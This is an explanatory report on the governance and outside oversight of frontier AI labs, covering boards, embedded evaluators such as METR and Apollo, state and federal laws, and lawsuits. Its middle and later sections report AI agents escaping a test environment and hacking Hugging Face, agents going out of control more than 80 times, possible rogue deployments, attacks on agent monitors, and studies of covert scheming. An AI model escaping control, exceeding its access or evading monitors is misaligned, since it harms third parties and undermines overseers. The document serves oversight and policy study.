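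The wording of the mission matters as well, because OpenAI's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission on safety questions. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners who have also lobbied Bonta, notes that OpenAI removed explicit references to safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring. Directors can still reason that an unsafe AGI wouldn't benefit humanity, but the new wording gives less support to an attorney general who accuses them of neglecting safety.

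#### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the commercial company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline for appointing another director who served only the nonprofit. He may attend the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

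*OpenAI Report Card* considers this the least OpenAI could do. It points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two finance executives who joined in July 2026, sit on both boards. Kolter and Christiano would need four of the nine shared directors to side with them for a majority of the Foundation's board. If the Foundation had to decide whether to replace the company's directors for neglecting its mission, most of the people voting would be judging themselves.

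The overlap has a reasonable defence, because directors who serve on both boards learn about the company's plans first-hand, and a separate nonprofit board could easily become as poorly informed as the one that dismissed Altman. But OpenAI can keep nonprofit directors informed without putting them on the commercial board. Christiano's observer seat gives him access to the commercial board's discussions, and Kolter already has a right to attend its meetings. OpenAI could extend the same arrangement to more directors.

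Separate directors would still face a financial conflict because of the Foundation's stake. Every $100 billion added to OpenAI's value makes the stake worth another $26 billion, which the Foundation could eventually spend on charity. Aprill said of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Directors who served only the Foundation might also be swayed by profits, because they would want more money for charity. Anthropic's trust avoids this problem because its share earns nothing.

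Some directors also have financial interests in OpenAI's suppliers. About two months after OpenAI signed the memorandum, it agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. Directors who own part of a supplier may find it harder to support a pause that would reduce its sales, even if the contract itself was good for OpenAI.

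### Who brings a release to the board

An overseer with the power to stop a release needs a chance to use it. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement that Anthropic's managers defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires approval from the board and the trust only when managers justify a risk largely by pointing to their rivals, and that rule is not known to be in Anthropic's certificate.

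OpenAI's managers also decide first. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards before Altman or his delegate decides. The Safety and Security Committee has a clearer power to halt a release than Anthropic's trustees do, but if it does nothing, management's decision stands.

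A charter could reverse this by forbidding a release until the overseers approve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that managers propose ten dangerous releases. The overseers learn enough about six of them in time, oppose half of those, and so stop three. If managers needed approval for every release, the overseers would examine all ten and, with the same judgment, stop five. They would also have to examine every harmless release, which would take time and might lead them to approve most proposals without much thought. Limiting the rule to models above a certain level of capability would reduce the work, but somebody would then have to decide which models were above it.

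This is one of the better arguments for charters because it suggests that poor drafting is part of the problem. A company could add an approval requirement to its certificate without waiting for a legislature. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly adopted such a requirement for releases in general.

Sceptics also complain that charter overseers rarely use the powers they already have. OpenAI's committee is a partial exception, because it has twice asked for a model to be delayed. Anthropic's trust is not publicly known to have removed a director. This could mean that the directors have done well, that managers avoid plans the trustees would oppose, or that the trustees don't pay enough attention. Records of plans that managers changed after hearing from the trust would help distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic has little reason to publish them.

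### Lawsuits over a neglected mission

If overseers inside a Delaware public benefit corporation fail, shareholders who own enough stock can take its directors to court. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's flotation cut the required holding from $30 billion of shares to $2 million, which a charity's endowment or a group of employees could own.

The lower threshold doesn't necessarily favour safety, because investors who think Anthropic gives up too much profit can sue just as easily as those who think it takes too many risks. Because of the statute's safe harbour, either kind of lawsuit is most likely to succeed when directors ignored the question or stood to gain personally.

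Anthropic's trust probably couldn't bring such a suit, because it holds only one share with no economic rights. It doesn't need to, since it can remove the directors it elected without proving anything in court. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake easily meets the ownership threshold, but most of the people who would decide whether to sue also sit on the board they would be suing.

Members of the public have neither option, and *Musk v. OpenAI* did little to change this, because Musk's claims failed for being filed too late. An appeal would have to overcome that ruling before a court could consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

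The result is also discouraging for donors, because a company usually drifts from its mission gradually, through changes that each look defensible at the time. A donor may not have enough evidence to sue until the pattern is clear, and by then the deadline may have passed.

Musk's lawsuit was more successful at producing information. Documents from the case showed that Altman had more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI.

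## The case for outside evaluators admitted by agreement

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but usually long after it has made the decisions they describe. Outside evaluators can learn similar information while the company is still deciding, if it lets them in. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed making this normal in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The news agency ANI listed his three steps as outside evaluators working inside each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Altman pledged the same day that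 OpenAI would match it.

On 29 September six companies made a looser promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic (2026) wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* that they pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

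The word "or" gives the companies a lot of latitude, because auditors and evaluators do different jobs. An auditor checks whether a company meets an agreed standard, while an evaluator tries to find out what a model can do and how dangerous it is. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science is still too young for auditing. The agreements so far mostly concern evaluation.

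### Starting before there is a law

Agreements can give outside evaluators access quickly. By 15 October, less than five weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic had given six employees of the nonprofit METR hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. They are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

Evaluators admitted this way can also study models the public has never used. Developers use new models internally, often to build the next ones, well before they sell them, so a test shortly before release can come too late. When METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, it had data on three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-times speed-up in the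 technical document for a released model, Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A reviewer who saw only released models would have missed part of the acceleration.

Supporters also expect lawmakers to learn from these agreements what to require. A legislature could require companies to give evaluators "adequate access" without knowing what that means in practice. METR has been finding out by trial and error, and its terms with companies have improved. Companies once required it to submit some of its evaluation reports for approval. In March 2026 it read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). By May it could publish a report on four developers without their approval, although they could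 still remove their own confidential information. METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, so at least one regulator can already draw on what it has learned.

The evaluators have found problems that the companies had missed. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Updates* records a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, also found new vulnerabilities. These exercises are small by either company's standards, and a large developer could support many more of them.

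There is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company and still be admitted. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research and found that it did not "adequately support" its conclusion. METR (2026) objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access that autumn.

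### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic may redact and the evaluator may object in public |
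| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

METR's team sees roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. The team may publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the information.

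Customer data and legal advice probably matter little to most questions about catastrophic risk, but model architecture matters more. Current models write out much of their reasoning in text, which safety researchers check for signs of deception. Some new designs could let a model reason for longer while writing down less, and an evaluator who can't see the architecture might have difficulty telling how much of the reasoning is missing from the text. METR could still test the model's behaviour, and it can report what it was unable to examine. But the architecture is one of the subjects on which outsiders most want a second opinion, and Anthropic withholds it for the understandable reason that a leaked design would help its competitors.

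Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes him as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and he points out that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice.

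Krell also warns that a team of six will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, so some problems will go unreviewed. He still thinks the arrangement is better than none, and Anthropic could meet his objection by admitting more people.

### Money, tokens and customers

By Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting this standard. Donors fund it, and it accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could keep operating after a dispute with Anthropic or OpenAI. But it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies to run their models, and it can't assess unreleased systems unless their owners cooperate.

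Accenture has closer commercial ties to Anthropic. Its AI business, Faculty, is working with Anthropic on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group, joint products and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Amodei said Accenture's use of the programming tool Claude Code would be Anthropic's largest deployment ever. Accenture earns money by persuading clients to adopt the models that Faculty evaluates. Faculty may do excellent technical work, but a client reading its reports would have good reason to ask about the relationship.

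Developers also choose their evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes concern among researchers and evaluators that the leading companies could influence reviews by restricting publication and controlling access. Days before Anthropic announced its terms, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR meanwhile proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Public pressure may have helped METR get better terms, though the negotiations were private.

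### The right to leave silently

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, was more ambitious than a review of one company. It covered 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw written reasoning, and shared information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to detect and stop them. It expected the situation to get worse within months.

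The companies couldn't veto the report, but until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw from the pilot without the public learning of it. METR acknowledged this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

A right to leave silently can make an industry look safer than it is. If six companies joined such an exercise, an evaluator found high risk at three, and two of those three left, readers would see one company in four at high risk. They would put the share at 25% when it was 50%. This example is hypothetical, and METR did not report that anyone had left.

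METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations had affected its work, though it stood by its conclusions. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR offered the silent exit partly to keep good relations, and it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful evaluator might drop such a claim anyway, so the high bar is the more serious admission.

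The companies' advantage may be smaller now that some have publicly promised to admit evaluators. Anthropic announced METR's embedded team on its website, so it could hardly end the arrangement unnoticed.

### OpenAI's control over access

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for information they needed for a task.

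OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate, but its staff argued about how much METR should see. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and named Korbak to the team that worked with METR.

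METR published its unflattering findings on 26 August. Fortune reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. The report caused widespread alarm, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident in September. So a limited inquiry can still embarrass the company that permits it. But OpenAI decided how much of its own failure outsiders could examine, and readers can't know what METR would have found with fuller access.

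OpenAI also redacted some findings from METR and Redwood's October test of its monitoring. On 16 November it signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable.

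Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's account out of a report when there is no other evidence.

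Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI gives each team the resources it thinks the assessment needs. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks for less than Altman pledged. OpenAI could still widen access after this first phase.

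### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows that an evaluator can learn a lot that the public may not be able to check. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October, separately from the embedded team. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it was staffed by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews. They also examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and the use of AI.

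METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8).

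That interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR suggested that the latter figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

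METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, AI accounts for about 80 percentage points of the 100% increase. On this simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without the extra help from AI.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, a broader right than it has over the embedded team's reports. It removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It could also publish its main conclusions, some of which its own staff disagreed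 about, but outsiders can't test how it reached them from the evidence.

Even so, the study gave the public information it couldn't have learned from Anthropic alone. Anthropic had written in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that the factor might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was therefore defensible, but it hid how close to two Anthropic thought the speedup was.

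METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Only someone who had seen the private data could have made that criticism with any confidence.

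Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who runs its Responsible Scaling Policy, replied the same day. He wrote that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions and that many of them matched his own. He admitted that "We redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

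McCandlish's safety argument is serious, because a published recipe for faster AI research could increase the danger METR was measuring. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose each one serves. Anthropic could let a second evaluator or a government body see the evidence in confidence and say whether it agreed with METR. That would keep the recipe secret and give the public a second opinion.

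The study is also an imperfect test of whether Anthropic will tolerate bad news. It appeared two weeks before the company's shares began trading, and investors may well have welcomed the finding that its models were improving twice as fast. A finding that Anthropic had to withdraw a profitable model would be a harder test of the arrangement.

### Staff who talk to evaluators

Evaluators need employees to tell them where to look. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators.

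The Information, a technology news site, had published a story on 1 September about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, claiming that a new technique made the model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began investigating the leak and suspected the three of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for the Hugging Face inquiry.

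Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied dismissing the researchers for raising safety concerns and said they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said that nobody had approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details.

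The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. He attributed his dismissal to "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, though she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

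Outsiders can't settle this dispute. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs and may have evidence it can't publish. But it has not shown publicly what the researchers disclosed, and some messages that might have cleared or incriminated them have presumably disappeared.

Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the dismissals may make evaluators' work harder. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that Wang worried employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for such conversations. Rules would help honest employees avoid mistakes, but an employee who broke one while reporting a danger would still need protection under whistleblower law.

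### What a company can take back

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic must give the embedded team broad access and let it publish without approval. Anthropic must also keep its redactions within the agreed categories and let METR criticise them. OpenAI has accepted narrower duties towards Apollo. If these terms are legally enforceable, an evaluator could sue over a breach, but it would have to consider whether suing would hurt its chances of being admitted again, by that developer or others.

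Neither company has given its evaluators a vote on whether to train or release a model. METR can warn that a model is dangerous, but Anthropic can release it anyway. A published warning could still have consequences, because directors, Anthropic's trustees, regulators and customers could read it, and managers could no longer claim that they hadn't been warned.

The companies can take back most of the rest. They can end an arrangement or decline to renew it, choose another evaluator next time, or interpret confidentiality more broadly. Apollo's assessment lasts only four months. The White House Accord doesn't prevent any of this, because it has no legal force and doesn't specify METR's level of access. A company that broke a public promise would lose some trust, and perhaps some customers, but it might accept those losses if it faced a sufficiently damaging report.

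## The case for oversight imposed by law

An evaluator that loses its access to an AI developer can complain publicly but usually can't get it back. A government can demand documents from a company that hasn't agreed to oversight, ask a judge to enforce the demand, and punish the company if it still refuses.

Supporters of oversight imposed by law also argue that only law can bind every competitor at once. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause largely because it didn't want to stop while its rivals carried on. In an invented example, two developers must each decide whether to delay a model until its safeguards are ready. If both delay, each gains 10 points. If only one delays, it gains 4 and its rival gains 14. If neither delays, each gains 6. Each developer gains more by releasing early whatever the other does (14 against 10, or 6 against 4), so both release early and get 6 points when they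 could have had 10. A law that took more than 4 points from any developer that released early would make delay the better choice for both, and each would gain 10.

The example assumes that the law applies to both developers. The European Union can regulate any company that sells its models there, and California can regulate any company that does business in the state, but neither can regulate a Chinese developer that stays out of both markets.

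### What the laws require

The table compares the main laws and proposals as of early December 2026. The first four are enacted, and the last two are proposals in Congress.

| Law | Who is covered | Access compelled | Independent audit | Stop power | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Companies that put such models on the EU market | Documents and the model itself | Not routine, but the Commission may appoint experts | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
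| California SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Reports only | No | No | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | Reports only | No | No | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Through auditors | Yes, every year | None known | — | Audits from 2028 |
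| FRONTIER Act | Developers training models above 10²⁶ operations | Full access for auditors in an earlier draft | Yes | Power to order corrections in a planned revision | $1 million per violation per day in an earlier draft | Not enacted |
| National AI Charter Act | AI companies, through federal charters | Government testing before release | Testing by government | Emergency shutdown | Could lose its charter | Not enacted |

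The EU AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the strongest powers of the four enacted laws. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk. The company behind such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. If the Commission has doubts, it can demand documents and then test the model, using outside experts and the source code if necessary. It can order the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company for refusing access or giving misleading answers, whether or not the model is dangerous.

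Most of these powers depend on a company putting the model on the European market. The Commission can take a model off sale, but the Act gives it no clear power to stop a training run in California or a developer's internal tests, such as the one in which the Hugging Face attack began.

California's SB 53 covers some internal use of models. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) explains that the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These larger developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger.

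SB 53 also lets California's attorney general sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own published safety framework. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore be penalised for secretly breaking a pledge to pause, but it could avoid the penalty by openly dropping the pledge first.

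New York's RAISE Act requires similar disclosures and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with its safeguards. None of the three states' laws is known to explicitly allow officials to halt a dangerous model.

Two other California bills concern auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed some protection against lawsuits over injuries for developers who chose to be certified by state-approved private bodies. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and letting the public report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill, in that form, required developers to undergo an audit, so the table leaves them out.

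### Bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a much stricter federal law. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The audit and transparency rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

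The sponsors later split the draft into several bills. The one on the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model documentation, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among the Act's requirements, which vary with the developer's size.

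The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Trahan has since moved towards tougher rules. On 19 November she outlined a revision that would let federal officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

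An order to correct safeguards could amount to a power to stop a model if the developer had to suspend the model until it complied, but the order would be much weaker if the developer could keep using the model in the meantime. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear which she intended.

The Democrat Pramila Jayapal has proposed going further with a National AI Charter Act. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval. The government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. This is the closest of the proposals here to how governments license nuclear plants, but it is still only a framework.

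Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Federal pre-emption of state law

Congress can also weaken oversight by overriding state laws (pre-emption), but so far it has declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

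President Trump has tried other ways to curb state AI laws. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws were already invalid where they conflicted with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the FTC had no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

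None of these measures is a statute, so the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois still stand. Federal pressure may have some effect anyway. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's broader AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one.

The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would make the federal law a minimum, so states could keep more protective laws. But laws can be strict in different ways. If a federal law required two audits a year, and a state law required only one but let the state order a model's withdrawal, a court might struggle to decide which was more protective.

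The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants a single national standard that would pre-empt state AI laws. It estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's assumptions, but its complaint about conflicting state rules is reasonable. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to freezing state laws for even three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

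### Protection for employees who report dangers

A regulator that can demand documents still has to know which ones to ask for, and employees can often tell it. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report, with reasonable cause, a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports.

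The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who can investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't mention outside evaluators or journalists, so it might do little for the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October if the cause was their contact with outside evaluators.

Europe's whistleblower rules, which now cover breaches of the AI Act, also protect some public disclosures, such as those made after authorities failed to act on an earlier report. In the United States, the June draft in Congress included protections for AI employees. Keith reports that Fiefia's proposal in Utah would also protect them, and that Fiefia plans to reintroduce it after withdrawing it earlier in 2026.

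### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

Governments have started to use their powers, mostly through investigations. The European Commission has requested information, and an FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry. Neither step means that a company has broken the law.

American states have put the most pressure on OpenAI. In June a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed it about its business practices and effects on users, according to Lyn's *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, California and Delaware began their own investigations. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes that Delaware issued its subpoena a year after approving OpenAI's restructuring.

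#### California's suit

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial company, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

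Bonta makes two claims, both under general laws much older than SB 53. He claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other people's systems. He also claims that its conduct is a public nuisance, a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state also cites an incident in June, when OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

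The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person OpenAI had misled as a separate violation. The order to change its practices would probably still matter most, because it could restrict how OpenAI tests its models.

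The case also shows how much a state can learn by asking. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. But Bonta says OpenAI has not answered his detailed questions about them. The complaint accuses the company of responding to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, 2026, citing CyberScoop).

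OpenAI denies that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

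No court has ruled on any of this. If Bonta is right about the subpoenas, a legal power to compel access is slower and weaker in practice than on paper. But unlike METR, he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over the documents, and a company that defies the order risks being held in contempt.

#### Florida's request to stop development

Florida has asked for something closer to a power to stop development. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June over harm to ChatGPT users. In late September he asked the court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and outside approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

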